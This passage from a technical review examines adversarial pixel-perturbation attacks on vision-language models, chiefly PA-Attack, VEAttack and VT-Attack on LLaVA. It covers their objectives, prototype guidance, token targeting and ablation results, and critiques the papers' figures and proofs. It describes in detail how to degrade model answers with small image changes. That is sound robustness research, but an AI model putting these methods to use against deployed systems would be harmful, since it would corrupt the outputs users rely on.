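If the undirected attack keeps changing the same tokens, strengthening it should do little further damage on tasks the model can still do. Mei and colleagues report that increasing the attack from 100 to 150 rounds raised the score reduction rate on VQAv2 only from 48.4% to 48.8%. Doubling the pixel budget to 8/255 lowered the score only from 38.4 to 36.3. VQAv2 scores can fall further, since the end-to-end attack made for VQAv2 lowered the score to 25.3 with the smaller budget.

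TextVQA fits this explanation less well. The 50 extra rounds raised its score reduction rate from 72.8% to 77.9%, and the larger budget lowered its score from 10.1 to 6.5. So the undirected search continues to damage at least one kind of question answering after its effect on VQAv2 has almost levelled off.

Comparing distance measures is another way to test this explanation. In *VEAttack*, Mei and colleagues compared three undirected objectives on LLaVA-1.5-7B at a budget of 4/255, keeping the encoder and the attacked tokens the same. One of the three was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which normally measures the difference between two probability distributions. Lower scores mean more damage.

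| Distance measure | COCO captions | VQAv2 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 39.6 | 53.6 | 64.3 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 34.3 | 33.2 | 60.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

Unlike cosine similarity, Euclidean distance has no upper limit, so an attack can keep increasing it by moving the same sensitive tokens further, or just by making their vectors longer. If the derivation is right, Euclidean attacks should therefore be more concentrated and do less damage, and they do the least damage on all three tasks. Mei and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2025, but about dimensions instead of tokens, writing that Euclidean distance might concentrate on a few dimensions while cosine similarity disturbs the features "holistically". This seems to conflict with their 2026 claim that a cosine attack overfits to a few tokens, but both could be true, since an attack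 can change every dimension of a few tokens.

The Kullback–Leibler result is a bigger problem for the explanation. This attack also has no direction, yet it leaves a VQAv2 score of 33.2, close to the 32.5 that PA-Attack reaches with guidance and its other additions, and it damages captions much less than the cosine attack does. On these figures, the lack of a direction can't be what keeps the cosine attack's VQAv2 score at 38.4, because another undirected objective lowers the score further. The 33.2 may be a misprint, though, because Mei and colleagues write that cosine similarity did the most damage on every dataset and at every budget, which contradicts their table. Rerunning this one comparison would take little work and would help check the figure.

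### From changed tokens to changed attributes

An attack that changed only a few tokens would change only a few attributes if the encoder stored different attributes in different tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. In its experiment, selected visual tokens were replaced with an average token just before they entered the language model. In all three models tested, both naming an object and locating it depended on the tokens that overlapped the object. If an attack damaged only the tokens that overlapped a bus, the model could plausibly still identify the people beside it.

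An object usually covers many tokens. A bus that fills a third of the picture covers about 85 of the 256, and the language model may use all of them to recognise it, so changing five of them won't necessarily make it mistake the bus for a truck.

Single tokens are also not very local. In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that randomly chosen patch tokens in the larger-input version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses drew on unrelated regions across the image. They compared each patch token with the words "dog" and "horse" to see where the encoder placed the animals, but the resulting maps looked chaotic and did not pick out either animal. The maps became clearer with value features, the vectors that self-attention mixes together, taken from the encoder's last layer before the mixing. The highest similarity to "dog" rose from 0.22 to 0.28, and to "horse" from 0.25 to 0.33.

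Nie and colleagues also found that a few strong channels dominate the patch tokens and correlate with the class token's summary of the whole image. The tokens most active in these channels were unusually long vectors. If an attack mostly changes tokens of this kind, it would disturb information about the whole scene, not a single attribute. That would help explain how an attack concentrated on a few tokens could ruin a caption, but it would make it harder to explain why particular answers survive.

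The two sets of results are compatible, because the information about an object may lie mostly within its outline but be spread over dozens of tokens that also contain information from elsewhere. If so, the inference from "few tokens" to "few attributes" holds at best when those tokens form a whole region, and the heatmaps do not show whether the dominant tokens do.

The number of changed tokens is also a poor guide to the damage. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, attacked LLaVA-Med, a medical model whose image encoder replaces each feature vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Changed tokens are easy to count in this model because each token either keeps its entry or gets another. They compared two attacks with the same pixel budget, one that stopped pushing a token once its entry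 had changed and one that kept pushing.

Both attacks changed nearly 100% of the tokens, but the one that stopped left 98% of the model's answers intact, while the one that continued moved the features about twice as far and left only 1% correct. Loughzali and colleagues used a small set of images and a different kind of encoder from LLaVA's, but their result is a reason to read heatmaps cautiously. An attack can change nearly every token and still do almost no harm, so spreading the changes more widely isn't enough by itself to make an attack affect more attributes.

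A direct test would list the attributes in each image, ask about all of them, and count how many answers an attack changes. *PA-Attack* does not include such a count. Benchmark averages can't replace it, because they don't show how many answers change for each image. Suppose a model correctly answers four questions about each of two photographs. Its score halves whether an attack spoils all four answers for one photograph or two answers for each, but only the second attack has the selective effect that Mei and colleagues describe.

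Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, come closer to a count by attribute. They used the same undirected patch-token objective at 4/255 and applied one perturbation per image across all questions about it. They scored questions about objects and their properties separately from questions about spatial relations. Accuracy often fell more on the spatial questions, though the pattern varied across models and benchmarks.

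Images with many relational questions may be more cluttered, which could explain the difference, so they repeated the comparison using only images with equal numbers of questions of each type. The difference remained. They also tested random noise within the same pixel limit, and concluded that the larger loss on relations came from the attack and not from image corruption in general.

This confirms that an undirected attack harms some kinds of answer more than others. It doesn't show that the attack reached only a few tokens, because evenly spread damage could produce the same result. To answer whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana, for example, the model has to recognise both objects. If each object independently has an 80% chance of remaining recognisable after the attack, the model can recognise a single object 80% of the time but both objects only 64% of the time, and it still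 has to compare their positions.

Some answers that stay correct under attack may also provide little evidence that the model still detects what is in the image. In an example from Banerjee and Saifuddin, LLaVA gets the biscuit question wrong under attack but still correctly answers "no" when asked whether the photograph contains cherries or peaches. A model that detected nothing in the photograph might also answer "no".

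## Guiding the attack toward a reference direction

If an undirected search keeps affecting the same few tokens, giving it a reference direction may help. PA-Attack does this with prototypes. Researchers first used such directions earlier, for cross-model transfer, to make an image perturbed on one model fool others.

### Directions taken from an existing attack

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, started from an image $x'$ that already fools a classifier. They recorded how the attack had changed the features at one inner layer and used that change, $d$, as a guide. A new search then moves the features as far as possible along it:

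$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; d \cdot \big(F(x+\delta) - F(x)\big), \qquad d = F(x') - F(x).$$

Here $F(x)$ is the layer's output for the clean image, and the dot is the sum of entry-by-entry products. The budget limits how much each pixel changes but doesn't directly limit how much the features change, so two perturbations with the same budget can change the features by very different amounts. Huang and colleagues expected larger feature changes to transfer better.

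Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of about 4/255. After 20 rounds of an ordinary attack on the classifier ResNet18, a different classifier, GoogLeNet, labelled 58.6% of the images correctly. After ten ordinary rounds followed by ten guided ones, it labelled 35.8% correctly. The guided images were slightly weaker against ResNet18 itself, whose accuracy was 7.6% instead of 3.3%. The guided attack transferred better when the guide came from a perturbation that fooled four models at once.

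In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) built the guide by adding up the feature changes from every round of the existing attack instead of using only the last, giving more weight to rounds in which the classifier's error was larger. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they perturbed images using ResNet-50 and tested them on ten other classifiers at a budget of about 8/255. The average success rate was 25% without a guide, 56% with the 2019 method and 60% with theirs. Guides from the first ten rounds worked better than guides from 100 rounds, which they attribute to later rounds overfitting to the source model.

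Both methods reward the length of the feature change as well as its alignment with the guide. If the guide is $(1, 0)$, a change of $(2, 1)$ scores 2 and a change of $(1, 0)$ scores only 1, although $(2, 1)$ is less aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the guide. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that this misalignment weakens the attack. The 2019 method produced changes with a similarity of about 0.90 to the guide, and these did less harm than smaller changes exactly along it.

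Their alternative needs no separate guide. It splits the classifier into an early part $h$ and a later part $g$, and shrinks the feature change by a factor $\gamma$ before computing the classification loss $L$ for the correct label $y$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\Big(g\big(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}(h(x+\delta) - h(x))\big),\, y\Big).$$

With $\gamma = 10$, the search looks for a feature change that would still mislead the classifier if the change were a tenth as large. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, this method fooled 13 ImageNet classifiers 57% of the time on average, compared with 47% for an extended version of the 2020 method and 22% for the ordinary attack.

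A good direction can therefore more than double an attack's success on other models. But every test involved choosing one label for an image, so the results don't show whether a direction helps an attack change more attributes.

A guide taken from an existing attack might preserve the problem that PA-Attack is meant to solve. In the earlier two-token example, the undirected attack moved the tokens by 3 and 0. If that change became the guide, moving the second token would add nothing to the new search's score. To spread the attack to neglected tokens, the guide would have to come from another source.

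### Changing the path of the search

*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) redirects the steps of the search instead of pulling the features toward a fixed reference. In each round, the method forms ten random mixtures of the current and earlier gradients and tries a small move along each. It keeps the moves that score better than the unperturbed image, computes new gradients at those points, and combines these gradients into the next update.

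The objective lowers the image's similarity to its own captions and raises its similarity to captions of other images. The full attack also replaces one word in the text.

For cross-task tests, Shen and colleagues perturbed images to disrupt ALBEF, an earlier vision-language model, when it matched images with captions. They then used the images on two other tasks:

- In visual grounding, a version of ALBEF had to locate the object that a phrase describes. Its average score fell from 56.9 to 42.1. The best earlier attack left it at 44.3.
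- In captioning, a different model called BLIP had to describe the image. Its CIDEr score fell from 133.0 to 104.6, a reduction of 21%. An earlier attack did equally well, at 104.3.

The captioning result mixes transfer across tasks with transfer across models. Shen and colleagues did not test question answering or measure how much the redirected search contributed to either result. They did measure its effect on transfer across models, where removing it from the image attack lowered the success rate from 13.9% to 11.6% when the target model retrieved captions, and from 18.7% to 16.6% when it retrieved images. The method therefore transfers to other tasks to some extent, but the redirected search may not be the reason.

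### How PA-Attack builds and uses a prototype

PA-Attack takes its direction from images unrelated to the one under attack. Some other attacks on vision-language models also use an outside reference, but theirs represents content the attacker chose. *Attacking Gray-Box Large Vision-Language Models with Adaptive SVD-Structured Adversarial Alignment* uses a target text, and *VCP-Attack*, by Zhao, Du and colleagues, uses several reference samples. PA-Attack's prototype doesn't need to represent chosen content because the attack aims only to make the output wrong.

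Mei and colleagues build the prototypes once and then reuse them for every image:

1. They pass 3,000 COCO photographs, none of them from the test set, through the vision encoder. Each photograph yields 256 tokens of 1,024 numbers, or 262,144 numbers in all.
2. They compress each set of features to 1,024 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs differ most.
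3. They sort the compressed features into 20 clusters with k-means, a method that groups similar items.
4. For each cluster, they go back to the full features and average them, position by position. The average is the cluster's prototype. It has 256 tokens, like a real image, and represents 150 photographs on average.

To attack an image, they compare its features with all 20 prototypes and pick the one with the lowest cosine similarity. In the photograph of the bus, the attack would then push each token away from its clean value and toward the prototype's token at the same position. With $v_j$ for the clean token, $v'_j$ for the perturbed one and $p_j$ for the prototype's, the attack maximises

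$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big[ -\cos(v_j, v'_j) + \lambda \cos(v'_j, p_j) \big].$$

The first term is the undirected objective and the second is the guidance. Mei and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, so the two terms have equal weight.

This is the formula to implement, because two others in the paper conflict with the description. One compares the prototype with the clean features, which the attack cannot change. The other has an extra minus sign, so maximising it would keep the features close to their clean values.

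Rewriting the objective shows where it sends a token, though Mei and colleagues do not do this themselves. Let a hat mean that a vector has been scaled to length 1. The cosine of two vectors is then the dot product of their scaled versions, so for $\lambda = 1$ each token contributes

$$-\hat v \cdot \hat v' + \hat p \cdot \hat v' = (\hat p - \hat v) \cdot \hat v'.$$

This score is largest when the perturbed token points along $\hat p - \hat v$, the direction from the clean token to the prototype. Take the clean token $(3, 4)$ again and let the prototype's token be $(4, -3)$. The undirected attack gives $(4, -3)$ and $(-4, 3)$ the same score, but with guidance $(4, -3)$ scores 1 and $(-4, 3)$ scores −1. The best direction is $(0.2, -1.4)$, which is 135 degrees from the clean token and 45 degrees beyond the prototype.

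The rewritten formula also shows why a distant prototype could work better as the reference. If the reference has a similarity of 0.9 to the clean token, the best direction is only about 103 degrees from the clean token, so the objective rewards a smaller turn. If the two are identical, the terms cancel and every perturbation scores zero.

PA-Attack also weights each patch token by the attention it receives from the class token in a middle layer of the encoder, averaged over the layer's attention heads. A patch that receives attention $a_j$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{20 a_j}$. Attention adds up to 1 across 257 tokens, so the average is about 0.004. A patch that receives 0.05 counts roughly 2.5 times as much as an average one.

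Attention shifts as the image changes, so Mei and colleagues compute these weights twice. They run 50 rounds with weights from the clean image, recompute the weights from the perturbed image, and run another 100 rounds. The prototype stays the same throughout. Further updates to the weights improved the results only marginally.

The weighting partly counteracts the guidance. Mei and colleagues report that spreading the changes over more tokens may reduce the focus on the most important ones, and that the weighting restores some of that focus. A good result for the full attack therefore doesn't by itself show that broader token coverage was the reason.

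### How much guidance adds

Mei and colleagues tested the parts separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. The table gives score reduction rates as percentages, so higher numbers mean more damage.

| Attack | Rounds | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | 100 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| Guidance only | 100 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| Token weights only | 100 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 50.9 |
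| Guidance and weights | 100 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 76.6 | 54.2 |
| Undirected | 150 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 77.9 | 48.8 |
| Guidance and weights | 150 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| Full PA-Attack (weights recomputed) | 150 | 96.5 | 95.7 | 86.3 | 56.4 |

Guidance alone increases the damage on all four datasets, with the largest increase, 3.8 points, on VQAv2. Running the undirected attack for fifty extra rounds adds almost no damage on VQAv2, but on TextVQA it adds more than guidance does.

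On VQAv2, guidance alone closes only about a fifth of the gap between the undirected attack and the end-to-end attack made for that dataset. LLaVA scores 38.4 under the undirected attack, 35.6 with guidance added, and 25.3 under the end-to-end attack. The full attack lowers the score to 32.5, closing a little under half of the gap.

Another test links guidance to question answering in particular. When Mei and colleagues halved the guidance weight $\lambda$ in the full attack, the VQAv2 reduction rate fell from 56.4% to 51.3%, and the TextVQA rate from 86.3% to 83.8%. The two caption results changed by 0.6 points or less. These results fit the idea that guidance helps the attack affect attributes that questions ask about and captions often omit. But the caption scores were already close to zero, so they had little room to change.

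On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full attack does more damage on all five benchmarks at a budget of 2/255 than the undirected attack does at 4/255. It lowers the VQAv2 score to 33.9, compared with 38.4 for the undirected attack, and the POPE score to 29.6, compared with 42.8. The full attack combines guidance with token weights and extra rounds, so its advantage can't be attributed to guidance alone.

The advantage on VQAv2 also depends on the model. At 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-13B scores 34.4 under the full attack and 37.6 under the undirected attack. OpenFlamingo-9B scores almost the same under both, at 32.6 and 32.8.

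Sampling error makes the effect of guidance alone less certain. With 500 examples per task, a VQAv2 score near 36 has a standard error of about 2.1 points. This corresponds to almost 3 points in the score reduction rate, close to the 3.8 points that guidance adds.

If both attacks used the same images, the difference between their scores is more precise than either score. The fall from 38.4 to 35.6 is a net loss of 14 correct answers out of 500. That loss would be convincing if guidance spoiled 14 more answers and restored none, but it could plausibly be chance if guidance spoiled 40 and restored 26, because the standard error would then be about 8. Mei and colleagues do not report these counts. The gains on the other three datasets make it likely that guidance has some effect, but its size on VQAv2 is uncertain.

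### How much the choice of reference matters

Mei and colleagues also varied how they built the prototypes. They used guidance alone for 100 rounds and again reported score reduction rates.

| Photographs | Numbers kept after compression | Clusters | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 91.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 20 | 92.8 | 77.1 | 47.6 |
| 2,000 | 1,024 | 20 | 92.6 | 79.8 | 47.5 |
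| 3,000 | 1,024 | 20 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| 3,000 | 1,024 | 10 | 94.2 | 77.6 | 51.2 |
| 3,000 | 1,024 | 30 | 92.3 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| 3,000 | 2,048 | 20 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 47.5 |

Three of the six settings do less damage to VQAv2 than the unguided attack. The setting with 2,048 numbers also averages 70.7% across the three datasets, slightly below the unguided attack's 71.0%, although Mei and colleagues write that every setting beats it.

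The setting they adopted, with 3,000 photographs, 1,024 numbers and 20 clusters, has the best VQAv2 result of the six settings. Its gain of 3.8 points is probably an overestimate, because the best of several noisy results tends to be inflated by chance. The average gain across all six is only 0.8 points.

The compression affects only how the photographs are grouped, since the prototypes are averages of the full features. Yet keeping 2,048 numbers instead of 1,024 lowers the VQAv2 result by 4.7 points. Either the attack is very sensitive to the grouping or much of the variation is noise, and in both cases the 3.8-point gain is an unreliable estimate. The benefit on TextVQA is more consistent, as all six settings beat the unguided attack, by 4.7 points on average.

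In another comparison, Mei and colleagues replaced the farthest prototype with other references. "Nearest" and "farthest" refer to cosine similarity with the attacked image.

| Reference | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 78.1 |
| Nearest single image | 33.4 | 64.6 | 86.2 | 61.4 |
| Farthest single image | 50.2 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 80.6 |
| Mean sample | 56.2 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 81.8 |
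| Nearest prototype | 53.4 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 81.6 |
| Farthest prototype | 56.4 | 96.5 | 95.7 | 82.9 |

The table overstates the benefit of guidance. The row without a reference matches the undirected attack after 100 rounds, while the row for the farthest prototype matches the full attack, which uses token weights and runs for 150 rounds. The other guided rows probably use the full attack too. A fair baseline would be the full attack with only the guidance removed, but Mei and colleagues do not report one.

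Comparisons among the guided rows are more useful. The nearest single image is a very poor reference, as expected from the rewritten objective, because the two terms largely cancel when the reference resembles the clean image. Among the prototypes, distance makes little difference. The nearest averages 81.6% and the farthest 82.9%. They differ by 3 points on VQAv2, which is about the standard error of one result.

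Averaging seems to matter more than distance. The farthest single image damages captions nearly as much as the farthest prototype does, but its VQAv2 result is 6.2 points lower. The mean sample, presumably the average of all the guidance images, comes within 0.2 points of the farthest prototype on VQAv2 without any clustering.

These results suggest an explanation for the effect of guidance that doesn't depend on how many tokens the attack changes. Suppose a clean token $v$ is the sum of $m$, the average token at that position across many images, and $s$, the part specific to this image. The undirected attack scores highest when the token points along $-v = -m - s$, so it pushes partly against $m$, which contains nothing about this particular image. If the reference is $m$ and the vectors have similar lengths, the guided attack pushes the token roughly along $m - v = -s$, against only the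 part that distinguishes the bus photograph from others.

Nobody has tested this explanation on PA-Attack. A simple test would be to subtract the average feature from all the features and then run the undirected attack. If that worked as well as the attack guided by a prototype, the benefit would come from ignoring what images have in common rather than from having a reference direction.

The subject matter of the prototypes also seems to make little difference. Mei and colleagues built one set from 3,000 scanned documents and another from 3,000 science images, then used each in the full attack on ordinary photographs. The table shows LLaVA's scores after the attack, so lower numbers mean more damage.

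| Source of the prototypes | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 4.1 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Scanned documents | 4.1 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Science images | 4.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Mei and colleagues describe this as robustness to the source of the prototypes, which is an advantage in practice. But it fits poorly with their argument that prototypes help because they combine diverse visual attributes. Scanned letters and forms contain few of the objects, colours and actions found in everyday photographs, yet prototypes made from these documents work almost as well. The comparison leaves out VQAv2, the dataset on which the choice of reference seemed to matter most.

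Guidance may also affect what replaces the original scene in the model's responses. In the example outputs, PA-Attack replaced both the man in the street and the plane with clocks. When Mei and colleagues asked what was under the plane, LLaVA's answer was a clock. Two photographs are too few to establish a pattern, but if many attacked images produced the same few objects, the reference would be adding false content as well as removing the original.

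### An attack that does better on VQAv2 without a prototype

VT-Attack is another gray-box attack on the vision encoder. It uses text from the model's own captions but no prototype. Mei and colleagues (2025) ran it for 1,000 rounds, and Mei and colleagues (2026) ran it for 150. The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores at 4/255 under VT-Attack, the undirected attack and PA-Attack.

| Attack | Rounds | COCO | TextVQA | VQAv2 | POPE |
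|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | 100 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |
| PA-Attack | 150 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| VT-Attack | 150 | 29.5 | 16.1 | 28.3 | 58.5 |
| VT-Attack | 1,000 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 21.4 | 60.1 |

After 1,000 rounds, VT-Attack leaves the VQAv2 score 11 points lower than PA-Attack does, a difference far too large to be sampling error. It also does slightly more damage than the end-to-end attack made for VQAv2. The longer search helps, but VT-Attack is already ahead after 150 rounds. VT-Attack also leads on LLaVA-1.5-13B, where it lowers the score to 27.6 after 150 rounds and 21.0 after 1,000, compared with 34.4 for PA-Attack.

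An attack on the encoder can therefore lower the VQAv2 score much further than PA-Attack does, even without a prototype, so the score that remains under PA-Attack is not the lowest that encoder attacks can reach.

VT-Attack is weaker in most other respects. It does less damage on COCO, TextVQA and POPE, and it is slow. Mei and colleagues estimated that attacking the full COCO captioning set with 1,000 rounds would take 65 hours, compared with 8.5 hours for the undirected attack. VT-Attack also loses its lead on VQAv2 at a budget of 2/255, where LLaVA-1.5-7B still scores 53.6 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 33.9 under PA-Attack. On OpenFlamingo-9B, PA-Attack is ahead at both budgets.

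Mei and colleagues acknowledge VT-Attack's "occasional advantages" on VQAv2 but stress that they don't extend to small budgets or other tasks. That supports PA-Attack as the better general-purpose attack. VT-Attack's advantage on VQAv2 is harder to reconcile with the idea that attacks do more damage to question answering simply because they affect more attributes. An attack that affects more attributes should do more damage to both captions and answers, but VT-Attack does more damage than PA-Attack to VQAv2 answers and less to captions.

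## Second explanation: the attack targets the wrong part of the encoder

In PA-Attack's street example, LLaVA still recognised the walking man after AttackVLM-ii. That attack has no reference direction, but another possible weakness is that it changes the class token, which LLaVA's language model never receives. According to the second explanation, an undirected attack transfers well between tasks once it acts on the patch tokens, which the language model does receive.

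### From the class token to the patch tokens

The original AttackVLM-ii moved an image's features in a specific direction. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used it to make models produce a chosen sentence. They used an image generator to make a picture of the sentence, then perturbed the input image to bring its overall feature vector closer to the picture's.

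In *VEAttack*, Mei and colleagues dropped the picture. Their version only pushes the class token $c(x)$ away from its clean value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\cos\big(c(x),\, c(x+\delta)\big).$$

They took a second class-token attack, which uses squared Euclidean distance, from the training method of Schlarmann and colleagues.

Both attacks change the patch tokens only as a side effect. The attacker works backward from the class token to find which pixels affect it, then changes those pixels. The class token collects information from the patches through attention, so pixels in heavily attended patches have the most influence. In the photograph of the bus, changing the patches on the bus might be enough to turn the class token. The attacker would then have little reason to disturb the patches on the two people.

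VEAttack (Mei et al., ICLR 2026), the undirected attack in the earlier comparisons, applies the cosine objective directly to the patch tokens. Mei and colleagues tested the choice of target by attacking LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255 through the class token, the patch tokens, or both.

| Tokens attacked | COCO captions | VQAv2 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token only | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
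| Class and patch tokens | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

Attacking the patch tokens instead of the class token raises the score reduction rate on VQAv2 from 33% to 48%. This 15-point gain is about four times the 3.8 points that guidance alone adds in PA-Attack.

Attacking both kinds of token does less damage than attacking the patch tokens alone. If the combined objective adds the two similarities, the single class token has as much weight as all 256 patch tokens together, so much of the search goes toward changing a vector that LLaVA does not use. The differences at 4/255 are only three or four points, and repeated runs can vary by nearly that much. For example, *VEAttack* reports POPE scores of both 59.1 and 61.6 for the same class-token attack. But the order is the same at 2/255, where the gaps on COCO and POPE exceed 11 points.

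Attacking the patch tokens does more damage than attacking the class token, but the damage is still uneven across tasks. The class-token attack removes 78% of the caption score and 33% of the VQAv2 score, while the patch-token attack removes 94% and 48%, so the gap is about 45 points in both cases. The caption score had little further to fall, which limits what this comparison can show, but more than half of the VQAv2 score remains even under the patch-token attack. In one example in *VEAttack*, the attack failed to change LLaVA's answer about the brand of a monitor.

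### What the two propositions establish

Mei and colleagues support their choice of target with two mathematical results. Proposition 1 is the lower bound from the first section, with its factor of about 0.597, and it means that a single-matrix projector can't cancel an attack on the patch tokens.

The bound concerns only the size of a change, so it would hold equally for one that turns the bus into a truck and one that alters only the texture of the road. The projector can also shrink changes in some directions much more than in others. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) gives this as a reason to attack the features after the projector.

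Results on LLaVA suggest that the size of the feature change doesn't explain why the answers survive the attack. Mei and colleagues found that larger pixel budgets produced larger feature changes both before and after the projector. Yet doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers the VQAv2 score by only about two points.

White-box attacks provide a stronger test, because they too can affect the language model only through the patch tokens. Schlarmann and colleagues lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's VQAv2 score to 0.0 at 4/255 by attacking each question separately with a series of methods. So for almost any question, some small pixel change alters the patch tokens enough to make the answer wrong. VEAttack acts on the same tokens with the same budget but leaves a score of 38.4. Its task is harder, since it must make every answer wrong with one perturbation and without knowing the questions, but the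 gap still shows that access to the right tokens is not enough.

Proposition 2 compares the two targets. It states that if both attacks change their own target by the same amount, the class-token attack has at most

$$\frac{3 + \epsilon_V}{\sqrt{n_v}}$$

times the effect of the patch-token attack on the language model's input. Here $n_v$ is the number of patches and $\epsilon_V$ is supposedly much smaller than 1. With 256 patches, the limit is about 3/16, or 0.19.

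The proof follows a change in the class token backward through one attention layer and then forward to the patch tokens. It assumes that every token gives each of the 257 tokens an attention weight near 1/257. It leaves out the feed-forward network that follows attention in every layer. It compares the smallest possible effects of the two attacks, not their actual effects.

Even under these assumptions, the limit should be higher. The 3 comes from the expression $2a + a^2$ with $a = 1$, where $a$ is the norm of the layer's value matrix times the ratio of the largest attention weight to the average. Mei and colleagues measured the norm at 1.23. With perfectly even attention, the ratio is 1, so the expression becomes $2(1.23) + 1.23^2 \approx 3.97$ and the limit rises from 0.19 to 0.25.

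Uneven attention weakens the result much more. Once the largest weight is about 2.5 times the average, the limit exceeds 1, so it can't be used to conclude that the class-token attack is weaker. Real attention is often that uneven. *VLMShield* (2026) gives an example where the class token attends evenly to the image in layers 1 to 4 but concentrates on a few regions in layers 20 to 24. The later layers are more relevant here because the proof concerns the last layer. PA-Attack's token weights also depend on the class token attending to some patches much more than others.

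More seriously, the proof assigns most of the change to the class token's starting value. That value is a learned constant, identical for every image, so changing the pixels cannot alter it. In an encoder with one layer, the attacker would have to move the class token entirely through the patches. Each patch contributes only 1/257 of the mixture, so moving the class token by 1 would require a total change of at least 13 in the patch tokens entering the layer, far more than the small side effect in the proof. In a real encoder with 24 layers, the class token picks up information about the image from layer to layer, so the true ratio of patch change to class token change could be anywhere between these extremes.

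Measurements provide better support for the conclusion. Mei and colleagues found that, at every budget they tried, the class-token attack changed the patch tokens much less than the direct attack did, both before and after the projector.

### The distance measure matters as much as the target

Targeting the right tokens is not enough, because an attack on the patch tokens can do less damage than one on the class token. In *VEAttack*'s comparison of distance measures at 4/255, the class-token attack with cosine similarity does more damage to captions, VQAv2 and POPE than the patch-token attack with Euclidean distance.

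The choice between these two measures hardly matters for the class token, where the Euclidean attack leaves a COCO score of 25.2 and the cosine attack 25.5. For the patch tokens, the scores are 39.6 and 7.1. This difference somewhat supports the first explanation, because an attack on one token can't concentrate on a few tokens at the expense of others. If the problem were concentration on a few dimensions within each token, as Mei and colleagues suggest, the Euclidean attack on the class token should be weaker too.

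The strength of the Kullback–Leibler attack depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 2/255 it is the weakest of the three attacks on every task. It lowers the VQAv2 score to 59.4, while the cosine similarity attack lowers it to 42.9. It is the strongest attack on VQAv2 only at 4/255.

Attacking systems that do use the class token also tests the second explanation. Mei and colleagues attacked a smaller CLIP model used as an image classifier on 12 datasets. Its average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 12.3% under the Euclidean class-token attack and to 7.3% under the patch-token attack with cosine similarity. Attacking the patches did more damage even though the classifier uses only the class token. Patch tokens may be a better target in general, perhaps because they give the search more information about how to disrupt the encoder.

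The size of the advantage depends on which encoder outputs the system uses, though. ReCLIP locates the object that a phrase describes by comparing parts of the image with the phrase in CLIP's feature space. On the RefCOCO validation set, its score fell from 48.2 to 28.9 under the class-token attack and to 27.1 under the patch-token attack, both at 2/255 with cosine similarity. At the same budget, LLaVA's captioning score was 40.9 under the class-token attack and 10.8 under the patch-token attack. This pattern fits the second explanation well.

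In some results for other vision-language models, the class-token attack is stronger. On OpenFlamingo-9B at 4/255, it lowers the POPE F1 score to 48.1, while the patch-token attack leaves it at 59.6. F1 is an awkward measure here because a model that answered "yes" to every question would score about 67 on a balanced set. On MiniGPT-4 at 8/255, the caption score is 5.4 under the class-token attack and 10.0 under the patch-token attack, though the text of *VEAttack* gives the second figure as 13.7. Mei and colleagues nevertheless write that the patch-token attack is consistently stronger on the models in that comparison.

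To test whether an attack should reach beyond the encoder, they also added the language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes in each layer, to the undirected objective. LLaVA's COCO score barely changed, from 7.1 to 7.3, and its Flickr30k score fell from 6.3 to 5.4, but the attack took almost four times as long. They reported no question-answering results for this version.

### VT-Attack: features, relations and meaning

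VT-Attack, which beat PA-Attack on VQAv2 without a prototype, acts on both kinds of token. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, combined three objectives:

- The feature term pushes each patch token away from its clean value.
- The relation term pushes each patch token away from the centre of its cluster. Before the attack, k-means sorts the clean tokens into groups, which often correspond to an object or region such as the bus.
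- The semantics term lowers the similarity between the class token and a caption of the clean image.

The relation term addresses a weakness in the feature term. Suppose a token is at 3 on a number line, the centre of its cluster is at 0, and the attack can move the token by 3 in either direction. The feature term rewards moving to 0 and moving to 6 equally, but a token at the centre of its cluster may still represent part of the bus. The relation term rewards moving to 6. It therefore gives the attack a direction that comes from the image under attack instead of from other images.

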